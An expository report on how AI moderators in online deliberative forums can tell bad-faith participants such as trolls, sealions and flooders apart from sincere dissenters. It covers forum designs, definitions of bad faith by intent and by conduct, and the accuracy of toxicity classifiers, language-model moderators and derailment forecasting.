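# How AI moderators should handle bad-faith participants in deliberative forums

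## Deliberative forums and how they are moderated

A deliberative forum is a discussion whose organisers ask participants to give reasons and weigh each other's views on a shared question. A familiar offline example is the citizens' assembly, in which members of the public meet to advise a government. Online forums range from debating boards and small video meetings to public consultations with tens of thousands of participants. Human moderators cannot read or hear everything in a forum that large, so organisers hand part of the work to an AI moderator. This report uses the term for any AI system that screens or removes contributions, facilitates discussion or sanctions participants, with or without human supervision. Participants who act in bad faith have an aim other than exchanging reasons, such as provoking, exhausting or misleading the others. They are difficult to moderate because,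 in a single comment, they can look much like people who sincerely disagree.

### What makes a forum deliberative

The idea of deliberative forums comes from deliberative democracy, a family of political theories holding that collective decisions get their legitimacy from reasoned exchange among equals, not from vote counts alone. In *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe four norms that most versions of the theory share: rationality (people back their positions with arguments), interactivity (they listen and respond to one another), equality (everyone has the same opportunity to contribute) and civility (they treat each other with respect). Under these theories, participants should also reconsider their own views and change them if the arguments warrant it.

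These norms can conflict. Someone badly hurt by a policy may write a furious comment that is uncivil but gives a reason nobody else in the discussion could have given.

Later theorists also counted personal testimony, storytelling and emotion as contributions. Calm, evidence-based argument is a learned style that some people have practised far more than others, so a forum that admits nothing else favours the well educated. Practice has moved the same way. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, a survey of the field by Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), reports that facilitators encourage participants to tell personal stories because this builds empathy. At a webinar summarised in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Better than Human?* (2025), Yen-Ting Hsu, a Taiwanese practitioner of public deliberation, argued that if two people get equal time to talk, the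 one with more cultural capital will still produce something persuasive faster. On this wider view, an AI moderator can't dismiss a comment just because it is emotional and offers no evidence, since such a comment may be exactly what the forum is for.

### Moderation and facilitation

Moderation means enforcing a forum's rules by flagging, hiding or removing content and by sanctioning participants. Facilitation means taking part in a discussion to improve it, for example by asking questions, summarising or inviting quiet people to speak. Korre and colleagues note that computer scientists have mostly written about moderation and social scientists about facilitation. Many authors use the words interchangeably, but the difference matters here because a facilitator's clumsy question annoys people, while a mistaken removal takes somebody's words out of the discussion.

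Moderators can hold comments for approval before they appear or act on them afterwards. Facilitators differ in how much they intervene. Deliberative Polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s, surveys a representative sample of people before and after they meet in small groups. Under its guidelines, human moderators should not express opinions, add outside information or even correct false statements; participants are supposed to correct each other.

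### Four kinds of forum

In a threaded discussion, people comment under an opening post and under each other's comments. A much-studied example is r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where someone posts an opinion and others try to change it. Posters must explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters, hold the view themselves, be open to changing it and be available to start replying within three hours, according to the rules quoted in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018). Comments must challenge some part of the view or ask a clarifying question (The Next Web, 2019). Participants in *Venire* (2024), a study of machine-learning support for panels of moderators, were told that the community allows controversial and even offensive views as long as the poster is open to persuasion.

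Humans have done most of the moderation in deliberative forums. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, counted 22,788 comments that moderators removed by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. Each removal serves as a public warning that can be appealed, and a third within six months brings a temporary ban. Such forums use AI mainly to flag comments for moderators or remove them outright. A disruptive person can answer anyone as often as they like, defend a view they do not hold, or ignore every reply. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, blame reply functions for flame wars and unlimited commenting for letting a few voices crowd out the rest.

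Live small groups give bad-faith participants much less room to disrupt. On the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, built for Deliberative Polling, 8 to 15 people talk by video, one at a time, in 45-second turns that they request by joining a visible queue. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people had used it by the end of 2025. The software transcribes the speech, tracks which prepared arguments the group has neglected, and prompts people who have not spoken, typically after three minutes. It also scores contributions for toxicity. If the score passes a threshold, a word filter is triggered, or a participant reports someone as abusive or off-topic, the software polls the others in the room and passes the result to human supervisors, who can mute the person temporarily or block them permanently. In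 an earlier design, described in Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), a majority in the poll was enough to cut the speaker off for a few minutes. The current design looks safer for dissenters, because a majority may well find an unwelcome opinion offensive. A disruptive person can still spend turns on insults or irrelevance, use the 15-second interruptions allowed for urgent points, or file groundless reports, which set off more polls.

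On a vote-and-cluster platform, participants vote on short statements instead of talking to each other. Polis, the best-known example, shows people one statement at a time, and they agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone else's. Software then groups participants who voted similarly and shows where the groups agree and disagree. In 2018, the German political movement Aufstehen drew 33,547 people into a single Polis conversation, the largest of the 119 that Gelauff (2026) studied in *It Takes Three to Converse*.

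Polis uses machine learning to sort votes and choose which statement to show next, but the convener, the person or body that runs the conversation, screens the statements. Under strict moderation, no statement appears until the convener approves it. Under permissive moderation, every statement appears immediately and the convener can remove it later. About half of the conversations with a known setting were strict. The platform's guide, The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*, advises conveners to reject nonsense, duplicates and statements that contain more than one idea. A disruptive participant can vote dishonestly, or submit junk or near-copies that take up other people's attention. Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that conveners later rejected, of which participants cast 89% and the software automatically recorded the rest for the statements' authors. Participants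 never learn whether the convener accepted their statement. According to Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, such screening takes a lot of trained labour, partly because an untrained moderator may censor topics that people have every right to debate. A language model is an obvious candidate for this work, but it could also censor valid topics.

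The last kind of forum gives AI the largest part. The Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes statements on behalf of a group. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, set out the procedure:

1. Each member of a group of up to five writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
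2. One language model drafts a number of candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings, so that the system in effect holds a simulated election.
4. Members rank the leading drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements from the critiques, and the members rank again.

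*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the original experiments, run in 2023, involved 5,734 UK residents. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The same paper cites the scholar Volpe's objection that a system tuned to produce consensus may work against deliberation, because Habermas never held that discussion should be steered towards consensus.

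Members write only to the Habermas Machine, so they can't insult or wear down one another. A disruptive member can still submit an insincere opinion or critique. Tessler and colleagues note that after the critique round, the system tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. This helps dissenters, but it would presumably help a lone saboteur too. Both Polis and the Habermas Machine have some built-in resistance to manipulation, but neither is immune.

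### Three kinds of AI moderator

The trained classifier is the oldest of the tools still in wide use. People label many comments, for instance as toxic or not, and training adjusts a model until its output matches their labels. The model then scores each new comment, and the forum's operators choose the score above which the forum acts. Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, supplied the Stanford platform's scores until 2026, when the developers replaced it with their own scoring service. Classifiers can also predict things other than toxicity. Behrendt and colleagues describe models trained to predict whether a comment needs a moderator's intervention, so that the software can suggest it to a human. A classifier can apply only the categories in its labels, so changing the rules means labelling and training again.

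A language model with a policy prompt works directly from the forum's rules, which the operators write in ordinary language. The model is given the rules and the comment, along with the preceding thread if the operators wish, and returns a decision, with an explanation if they ask for one. Operators can change a rule by editing one sentence. They can also apply rules that a toxicity score doesn't cover. ChangeMyView, for example, requires posters to be open to changing their view, which has nothing to do with rude words, and a model can at least look for signs of openness in how someone answers objections. However, in the studies that Korre and colleagues surveyed, mostly of models from 2024 and earlier, language models labelled politeness, disagreement and toxicity reliably but struggled with irony, humour and other judgements that depend on social norms.

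Some AI moderators act as conversational facilitators and write to the participants. They may ask the group a question, summarize where it stands, or talk to an offender before anyone imposes a sanction. They can also work privately. In an early experiment that Behrendt and colleagues recount, an assistant built on GPT-3 suggested gentler wordings before people sent messages in one-to-one conversations about gun control. The quality of the conversations improved, and people felt better understood. The Stanford developers decided against giving their software a moderator's persona because they thought participants should address each other and run the discussion themselves, but their platform still facilitates through its queue and prompts. Real systems often combine the types, with a classifier flagging a problem and another system or a person deciding what to do about it.

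### The two errors

Any moderator, human or AI, can remove a sincere participant or contribution, which is a false positive, or leave a disruptive one in place. For a given system, lowering the threshold for removal catches more trolls but also more innocent people. ChangeMyView users reported both errors in a small survey in *Thread With Caution* (2022). Seven agreed that moderators often removed comments that did not deserve it, and nine agreed that comments that deserved removal often stayed up.

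How to balance false positives and false negatives depends on what the forum is for. An entertainment feed is meant to keep people watching or scrolling. If its filter wrongly removes a post, the author has a grievance, but the feed shows something else and most users don't miss the post. A deliberative forum can't replace a lost contribution this way. Tessler and colleagues cite Habermas's ideal of full inclusion, under which a discussion shuts out nobody who has something relevant to add. A false positive violates that ideal, and the other participants lose an argument they might have needed to hear. The result suffers too, because organisers present it as what a group of citizens thought after hearing each other out, without saying that someone was excluded. In a Stanford room of 8 to 15 people, one wrongful block removes between a fifteenth and an eighth of the group. If the participants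 are a representative sample, it also removes someone who represented many people outside the room. People more readily accept decisions they dislike when they believe the process was fair and inclusive, as Enríquez and colleagues argue from earlier research, and wrongful removals weaken that belief.

The errors also differ in how easily a moderator can undo them. A supervisor who lets a doubtful speaker continue can still mute them five minutes later. If the supervisor wrongly blocks someone from an hour-long session, that person may win an appeal the next day, but the discussion will already be over.

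Leniency also has drawbacks. Harassment falls disproportionately on women and members of historically marginalised groups, and Goldberg and colleagues note that it has led some of them to stay out of public discussion. A moderator who tolerates an abusive participant for the sake of inclusion may lose several others, whose departures won't be recorded as removals. The case for treating false positives as the worse error is strongest when the evidence against a person is ambiguous and the harm they do is slight, and it weakens as the abuse becomes clearer.

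## What bad faith is and how it differs from dissent

The strength of the evidence against a participant depends on how bad faith is defined. Suppose someone posts six furious replies in an hour to a proposal to close a local clinic. If bad faith means wanting to disrupt, the moderator has to work out why this person is so angry. If it means refusing to correct a breach of the rules after someone has pointed it out, the moderator has to check whether anyone did so and how the person responded. Researchers use both definitions, and either can lead a moderator to mistake dissent for bad faith. Dissent is sincere disagreement with the majority, the organisers or the rules, however unpopular or angry.

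### Defining bad faith by intent

Definitions of trolling usually refer to the troll's intent. *A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models* (Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho, 2025) starts from Bishop's older definition of trolling as posting messages "intended to be provocative, offensive, or menacing". That would cover much honest political speech. For example, a campaigner who tells councillors that they have blood on their hands intends to provoke them to make a point.

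*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trolling from heated argument more carefully. The study collected 182,707 public conversations involving Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, from March to early October 2025, and used another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge which ones contained trolling. The instructions to Gemini described a troll as someone who enjoys causing conflict, has no stake in the subject and will abandon their own points to create more chaos. Someone in a heated argument cares about the subject and wants to prove a point, even if they insult people along the way. The instructions also treated persistent questions as legitimate when the person wants to understand or challenge a claim, and as trolling when the questions are insincere, repetitive and meant only to exhaust the other side.

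An AI moderator that followed this description would leave most dissenters alone. However, the same prompt then gave much cruder decision rules. The model had to answer "yes" if a conversation contained sarcasm, bad-faith questions or clear misinformation, or if it was meant to provoke or annoy. It could answer "no" only for straightforward questions or statements with nothing provocative or misleading in them. The rules would therefore flag a sarcastic but committed opponent of a policy, even though that person doesn't fit the description. One of the paper's own examples of provocation is an exchange most people would call a joke, in which one user would like to see AI "go on a three-day bender" and another asks Grok whether AI can drink.

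Migliarini and colleagues do not report how often the trolling labels matched human judgements. They rely on earlier studies in which leading models agreed well with human annotators on complex social questions, and they acknowledge that automated labels may be biased. It is also unclear whether the model followed the careful description or the crude rules. The labels apply to whole conversations, so when several people took part, a "yes" doesn't show who was trolling. GrokSet is useful mainly as an example of how to write down the intent definition, and of how a policy prompt can undermine that definition a few lines later.

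The obvious objection is that nobody can observe intent. Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho describe a scheme from 2018 that separates four things: the author's intent, whether the author hides it, how others interpret it, and how they respond. A forum's records contain the responses, and a moderator can often infer the interpretations from them, but the records don't contain the intent. Interpretations are also least reliable where dissenters most need protection, since people who find an opinion outrageous may well assume that nobody could sincerely hold it. A moderator who relies on other people's reactions in effect lets the majority decide who is sincere.

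Defenders of the intent definition can reply that people infer each other's aims from behaviour all the time. GrokSet's instructions already mention some behaviour that would count as evidence, such as abandoning one's own points or repeating a question without engaging with the answers. This is a good reply, but such behaviour shows up only over several turns, so a moderator who takes the definition seriously can rarely apply it to a single comment.

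The definition also misses some people who act in bad faith. Suppose a lobbyist floods a consultation with hundreds of near-identical comments, or a zealot wears opponents down with endless demands for sources. Both care about the subject and want to win, rather than to amuse themselves, so GrokSet's contrast between trolls and angry arguers would class them as arguers, even though neither is exchanging reasons with anyone. Because people can sincerely believe in a cause and still act in bad faith towards others in the discussion, a moderator needs to look much more at how someone treats the others' answers than at how strongly they hold their view.

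### Defining bad faith by conduct

The second definition of bad faith is repeatedly refusing to repair breaches of deliberative norms. It comes from *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026), which analysed 32 interviews with Reddit moderators who together oversaw 123 subreddits (Reddit's communities). The study began from the observation that real discussions, including ones that turn out well, routinely break the norms of deliberative theory. The moderators' ideas of quality broadly matched the theory on civility and rationality, but not on equality, because they gave priority to excluding people who act in bad faith.

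The word "repair" comes from conversation analysis, the study of how people talk to each other. Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, describe three steps: something causes trouble, someone draws attention to it, and someone puts it right. For example, one person says they loved Paris, a friend asks if they mean London, and the first person corrects themselves. In norm repair, the trouble is a breach of the forum's rules. A participant calls another an idiot, a moderator points this out, and the participant rewrites the comment, apologises or refuses.

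A first breach is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. People break rules because they are upset or have misread the forum's tone, and *The Role of Self-Interest in Deliberation* describes participants forgetting the norms as a key problem. How they respond to a reminder is stronger evidence.

The interview study grew out of Goddard's (2024) doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics. *Assessing the quality of online dialogue* found that moderators were less concerned with violations than with the intentions behind them, and that they used warnings, among other things, to find out what those intentions were. A warning helps because it gives someone who lost their temper an easy way to carry on, but is of little use to someone who came to cause trouble. Seering (2019) had similarly found that many volunteer moderators preferred to engage personally with people who misbehaved instead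 of leaving the problem to bans or algorithms.

This suggests a way to combine the definitions. Intent makes something bad faith, and conduct after a challenge is the evidence on which a moderator may act. Conduct is especially useful to an AI moderator because it leaves a record. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026), a comparison of Reddit with Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, treats challenges, follow-ups, repairs and public corrections as observable events. A repair may be a clarification, an apology or a piece of evidence. Software still has to interpret language to recognise an apology, especially a grudging one, but this takes much less guesswork than inferring a motive.

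The interviews record how moderators think about their job, but they can't establish that the test works. They don't show how many of the people these moderators excluded were sincere, and a moderator who wrongly bans someone for bad faith has little chance of finding out.

A moderator should not treat silence as a refusal. Goddard and Gillespie studied 3,750 Reddit posts from 25 subreddits, along with their comments. About 58% of these discussions contained at least one attempt to repair a misunderstanding, and 44.8% of the attempts got no reply. Comment threads averaged only 3.6 turns, so many people had presumably just left. The article also cites research by Paakki and colleagues in which trolls ignored repair attempts to derail the conversation. If trolls and ordinary users both fail to answer, a moderator can infer almost nothing from silence. An official warning may get more replies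 than these attempts did, but the safe rule is still to count a response as a refusal only when the person keeps posting after the challenge and either repeats the breach or says they won't correct it.

A patient troll can also pass the test by apologising every time and then repeating the offence. Moderators can deal with this by counting only a change in behaviour as a repair, so that the fourth apology for the same insult counts as a refusal. Someone who needles the same person for weeks without breaking a rule is harder to deal with, because the conduct definition covers only what the rules cover. A forum that wants to stop this needs a rule against following people from thread to thread.

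Some breaches are harder to point out than others. *Norm violations in online discourse* argues that moderators should target breaches of norms, and it distinguishes civil norms from epistemic ones, which concern how people handle claims and evidence. It reports that users asked about moderation scenarios largely agreed on whether to remove civil violations but disagreed widely about epistemic ones. Most people who are told they called someone an idiot can at least see what the moderator means, but people who are told they ignored an answer may honestly believe that it was no answer. Sealioning, the practice of wearing people down with polite, endless demands for evidence while ignoring the answers, is an epistemic breach, so an AI moderator should need more evidence before it treats a refusal in such cases as bad faith.

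Some forums give participants no chance to repair what they said. Polis has no replies, so nobody can challenge the author of a statement and see how they respond. The convener has only the statement to go on, so it makes sense to judge whether it is usable without judging whether its author acted in good faith.

### Norms that favour the privileged

Norm repair makes the right to take part conditional. This is arguably still a form of equality, since everyone gets the same chance to repair a breach, but only if moderators challenge everyone alike and the norms are about equally easy for everyone to follow.

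Carstens and Friess (2024), in *AI Within Online Discussions*, found that AI tools for improving online discussion concentrated on rationality and civility. The tools reduced rationality to the presence of argumentative structures and civility to the absence of certain verbal markers, both of which software could detect. Researchers who considered fairness looked mainly for bias in the data. Carstens and Friess think the larger problem is that, even with unbiased data, such tools favour people with more access to education and risk excluding minority voices. They argue that because these effects are predictable, ignoring them amounts to objectionable indifference towards the people who lose out.

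The conduct definition is also open to this criticism. If the forum counts an angry tone as a breach, someone who speaks angrily whenever they talk about their eviction will breach the rule repeatedly. After the third warning, the record will show repeated refusal to repair, and a moderator who follows the procedure correctly will remove a dissenter.

A forum should keep its civility rules, because abuse drives out many of the same people whom Carstens and Friess want to protect, but it should define a breach narrowly. "You people are parasites", addressed to other participants, is a breach because it attacks them. "This policy is a disgrace and whoever wrote it should be ashamed" attacks a decision, and a forum on public policy ought to allow that. The forum should also accept "Fine, I meant the policy, not you" as a repair, just as it would accept a polished apology.

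Carstens and Friess wrote when developers relied on detecting argument structures and rude words. An operator can now ask a language model to look for a reason inside a furious comment, so moderation no longer has to use politeness as a proxy for good faith. But operators who only write "be civil and support your claims" into a policy prompt will bring that proxy back.

### Refusing a bad rule

Some people refuse to repair a breach because they think the rule is wrong, and sometimes they are right. The subreddit r/NeutralPolitics, for example, requires a qualified source for every factual claim and excludes anecdotal evidence, according to the rule quoted in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023). The rule makes sense in a community devoted to checking claims, but in a consultation on disability benefits it would shut out a claimant describing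 what her assessment was like. If she posts her account again after a warning, she has repeatedly refused to repair a breach, even though hers is the kind of account the consultation most needs.

One reply is that enforcing a rule and finding bad faith are separate decisions. The forum may hide the claimant's comment for as long as the rule stands, but that doesn't make her a troll, and a moderator shouldn't put her on the same path to a ban as someone who keeps posting insults. The observable difference is that she says what is wrong with the rule. Giving reasons about how the discussion should run is a kind of dissent.

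It is more workable to keep a rule in force while considering each objection to it in a separate place than to suspend the rule whenever someone calls it unjust. Trolls can learn to make that claim too, and the forum would soon have no rules. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) describes how leaders of communities on Reddit and on Fandom, a platform for fan sites, revise their rules. They discuss problems in group chats and test drafts on imagined borderline cases. Members influence the process by flagging posts and complaining, and on Reddit by voting on comments in threads about the community itself.

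Trying out drafts would probably have exposed the problem with the sourcing rule, if somebody had thought of the claimant. The votes are less reassuring, because leaders learn from them what most members want, and a rule that silences a minority may be popular. A citizens' panel that meets for an hour can't change a rule next month, as a Reddit community can, so its organisers would do better to enforce only a few rules that no sincere participant would need to break, such as a ban on threats.

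### ChangeMyView's rule against accusations

If bad faith is so hard to establish, participants who accuse each other of it will often be wrong. r/ChangeMyView doesn't allow them to. Koshy and colleagues set out the community's five rules for comments:

1. A direct reply to a post must challenge some part of the stated view or ask a clarifying question.
2. Users must not be rude or hostile, even if the other person started it.
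3. Users must not accuse anyone of arguing in bad faith or of being unwilling to change their view.
4. Users whose view has changed must award a "delta", a point displayed beside the recipient's name, and explain the change. They may not award deltas for anything else.
5. Comments must contribute something meaningful, which excludes bare links and jokes.

Someone who doubts that another user is genuine should ask clarifying questions and, if the behaviour continues, message the moderators. This resembles norm repair, except that it ends in a private report instead of a public accusation. The community still requires posters to be open to changing their minds, but it leaves moderators to judge whether someone is acting in good faith. This is sound because an accusation shifts the discussion from the view to the person, who can hardly prove their own sincerity. Accusations are also an easy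 way to attack anyone with an unpopular opinion. The disadvantage of reporting privately is that a user who has correctly spotted a sealion can't warn the others and has to rely on moderators to act.

Koshy and colleagues surveyed 798 users of the community in 2022. On a five-point scale, average support was above 4 for every rule except the ban on accusing others of bad faith, which got 3.5. Fewer users recognised this rule than any other real rule in a list that included decoys. The researchers suggest that users may consider it unnecessary. A moderator who saw the results said the team had adopted the rule because many users did not regard such accusations as inherently rude.

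The users also said whether they would remove comments that somebody had reported, with two users judging each comment. Of the 229 reported as bad-faith accusations, both users wanted to remove only 22, and both opposed removing 107. Across the five rules, users' opinions correlated only weakly to moderately with what moderators had done (0.15 to 0.45). Showing users the text of the rules didn't clearly improve the match, and Koshy and colleagues infer that the rules may have no single clear interpretation. In a small pilot, four moderators also disagreed with the original decisions on 26% of the comments. Reported comments are more contentious than most, so these figures probably overstate disagreement about moderation in general.

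Low support doesn't show that the rule is a mistake. A rule that stops the majority from calling dissenters insincere may well annoy the majority, and Koshy and colleagues accept that protecting minorities can matter more than agreement with users. The results are a bigger problem for anyone who plans to paste such a rule into a policy prompt. If users and experienced moderators read the same words differently, a language model will also have to apply one reading, so its operators should settle difficult cases in advance. An AI moderator should also follow the rule itself and avoid calling participants insincere. It can tell someone, "You have asked this three times, and you haven't addressed the answer above." The person can check and dispute that statement, which they can't do with "You are arguing in bad faith."

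### Five behaviours and their innocent look-alikes

The more detailed list that Migliarini and colleagues gave their model includes three of the behaviours below, provocation (which GrokSet calls baiting), sealioning and derailing. They defined each by its purpose: provoking emotional reactions, exhausting people or disrupting the conversation. A moderator also needs observable facts. Those in the right-hand column are inferences from the two definitions, and how well software can detect them is a separate question. Nearly all of them depend on what happens after somebody asks the person a question or makes a request.

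| Behaviour | Innocent look-alike | Observable fact that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| **Provocation:** inflammatory remarks meant to get an angry reaction | Someone hurt by a policy who puts a real point harshly | Asked what they mean, the angry person states a claim and stays with it. The provocateur drops the point once people answer it and tries another insult. |
| **Sealioning:** polite, endless demands for evidence whose answers are ignored | A newcomer or sceptic who wants to see the evidence | The sceptic's next question takes account of the last answer, if only to say why it fails. The sealion asks again as though nobody had answered. |
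| **Derailing:** changing the subject to break up the discussion | Someone who believes the organisers have left out the real issue | The dissenter explains the connection when asked, or takes the issue to a separate thread. The derailer does neither and keeps interrupting the original one. |
| **Flooding:** posting so much that others can't follow or be heard | An enthusiast with a lot to say | The enthusiast's posts make different points, and they post less or combine them on request. The flooder continues with near-copies. |
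| **Insincere positions:** pretending to hold a view in order to mislead or provoke | A devil's advocate, or someone who has changed their mind | The devil's advocate admits it when asked, and the other person can say what changed. The pretender gives conflicting accounts of their own views or experience and won't explain them. |

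## Detecting disruptive participants from comments and from their record

Most of the facts that separate a troll from a dissenter emerge over several turns, but most detection software analyzes one comment at a time. An AI moderator can also follow a whole conversation and forecast whether it will turn hostile, or review everything a participant has posted. This provides more evidence, but it also tempts operators to act against the person instead of the comment, which makes mistakes more harmful.

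Four standard measures describe a detector's accuracy. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of actual violations that it flags. The F1 score combines the two into a number between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate contributions that the detector flags.

### A single comment

For most of the past decade, the usual tool for screening comments automatically was Perspective API, which the Stanford platform used until 2026. It gives a short text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective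 and concluded that it was never fit for the central role researchers gave it.

The scores are easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised them against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. In a forum where only one comment in fifty is toxic, a score of 0.8 is much weaker evidence, and far fewer than four in five comments with that score are likely to be toxic. The service also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, without the surrounding conversation. That is about the minimum length of a post on r/ChangeMyView, so the service would miss most of a long post.

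Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of the service on tweets from the US Congress, in which no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33 against human judgements of political incivility. Many of the service's errors come from missing context. It flags people who argue against hateful remarks and misses hatred that readers recognise only from background knowledge.

Raising the threshold improves precision but misses many more toxic comments. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) compares Perspective's scores with five people's ratings of each of 16,000 Reddit comments. At a toxicity threshold of 0.9, about half the flags were right. Perspective's separate severe-toxicity score reached a precision of 0.75 at the same threshold, but its F1 was 0.02, which implies that it caught only about 1% of the comments that the raters considered toxic.

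Even a perfectly accurate toxicity score would be a poor test of bad faith, because a sealion asks insincere questions politely, and someone sincerely describing their eviction may not be polite.

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a stand-alone tool. Jigsaw will not help users migrate directly to another service. On the support page *Google Perspective API*, staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, say general language models are more flexible and cheaper, and recommend using them instead through the company's own AI plugin.

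A language model with a policy prompt can read the preceding thread as well as the comment, which removes Perspective's most obvious weakness. Some models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are made for moderation, and anyone can download their weights. Hartmann and colleagues consider these models an improvement because the operator supplies the definition of a violation. They also point out that this gives a lot of power to whoever writes the prompt, and that operators track versions of their prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

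Updates to a model can change its moderation decisions. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions, and when researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A company that hosts a language model can also replace it without changing its name. A forum might then allow a comment in March and remove an identical one in April, even though its rules hadn't changed. Operators can reduce this risk by using a model whose version they control, saving every version of the prompt, and retesting the model and prompt on a few hundred of the forum's own past decisions whenever anything changes.

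The accuracy of language models depends heavily on what they have to detect. *Can We Use Automated Approaches to Measure the Quality of Online Political Discussion?* (Kroon, Trilling and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 automated measures, ranging from word lists to GPT-4o, on 3,862 hand-coded comments about news videos. Performance varied strongly between groups of models.

In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, published in October 2026, Frey, Puschmann and colleagues report more encouraging results. They compared several open-weight language models and applied the one with the best balance of accuracy, size and speed to 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. They looked for rationality and civility but also for emotion and storytelling, which are harder to detect because people often express them indirectly and few comments contain them. They conclude that language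 models can capture these reliably. This matters for dissenters because a moderator that recognises a personal story has less reason to treat it as a comment without an argument.

The same study found that public speakers were mostly civil and rational, while other users were more often uncivil but also engaged more with each other. A forum that removed comments for incivility alone could therefore lose some of its most interactive participants. The study measured the qualities of comments, not the sincerity of commenters, so it doesn't show that a model can recognise bad faith.

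A model can also score high on a troll-detection task mostly by relying on an easy clue. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-National Information Attacks*, looked for accounts run from abroad to influence readers of Naver, South Korea's most widely used news portal. They labelled a comment as trolling if it appeared to come from a particular foreign state and morally condemned or praised a country in a way that served that state. After they trained GPT-4.1 on 300 labelled examples, it reached an F1 of about 0.95 on 1,000 test comments.

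But the data included the region each user wrote from, which made foreign origin almost trivial to spot. When the same model had to identify which country a comment condemned, its F1 was only 0.52. Human annotators agreed only moderately about which moral emotions the comments expressed. A forum that wants to catch sealions has no clue as convenient as a region marker, so it should expect an F1 closer to 0.52 until its own tests show otherwise.

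### A conversation

Toxicity detection classifies abuse that has already happened. Derailment forecasting tries to predict whether a civil conversation will become hostile, while a moderator can still intervene (*Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, 2026). After each new comment, the model uses the conversation so far to estimate the probability that a personal attack will follow, and the system raises an alert when this probability passes a threshold.

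The main test of whether a model can predict that a conversation will turn hostile uses 20,576 conversations from r/ChangeMyView. Half of them end with a comment that moderators marked as rude or hostile, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) reports an accuracy of 70.9% for the best-performing model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained for this task. The model flagged 76.1% of the conversations that turned hostile, on average about four comments before the attack, but it also raised a false alarm in 34.3% of those that stayed civil. Four older models in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) had lower accuracies, from 66% to 69%, but similar false alarm rates.

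To test whether people do better, the researchers turned the task into a game. Nine volunteers read conversations one comment at a time and chose either to raise an alert or to reveal the next comment. By their second round, they were about as accurate as the model. They raised false alarms in fewer of the civil conversations (15.6%, compared with the model's 36.2% on the same sample) but also caught fewer of the attacks (55.6%).

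The volunteers were better than the model at recognising when an argument was about to cool down. Tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alerts, but after only 24% of theirs. Greater tolerance of tension doesn't explain this, because on average they raised alerts at a lower level of tension than the model did, as measured by the model's own probabilities. The experiment was small, with nine people and 84 conversations, but the difference was large.

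The researchers then programmed the software to wait similarly before predicting an attack. When the probability of an attack passes the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and the forecaster scores the conversation again with each one added. If more than seven of the ten bring the probability back below the threshold, the system waits for the real reply. This cut the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7% with no loss of overall accuracy, although recall fell to 68.4%. A control version that waited at random had lower accuracy and a higher false positive rate.

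Where the system had kept its alert, the replies that followed included phrases such as "you sound like" and "people like you". Where it had waited, people more often clarified what a word meant or softened a claim with "I would argue". Some of these replies are attempts at repair, so a moderator that acts at the first sign of tension may interrupt people who were about to sort things out themselves. However, with this method the system now misses almost a third of the attacks. That is acceptable if the alternative is to interrupt a sincere argument, but much less so if the target has already suffered weeks of harassment.

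A forecast also describes the conversation as a whole and doesn't identify who is at fault. Someone with an unpopular opinion may attract hostility while behaving well, and the predicted risk would still rise. Sealioning is a worse case, because the sealion stays polite while wearing the other person down, and the attack that the model correctly predicted comes when that person loses their temper. A forecast can therefore justify reading a thread, but it is weak grounds for sanctioning anyone in it.

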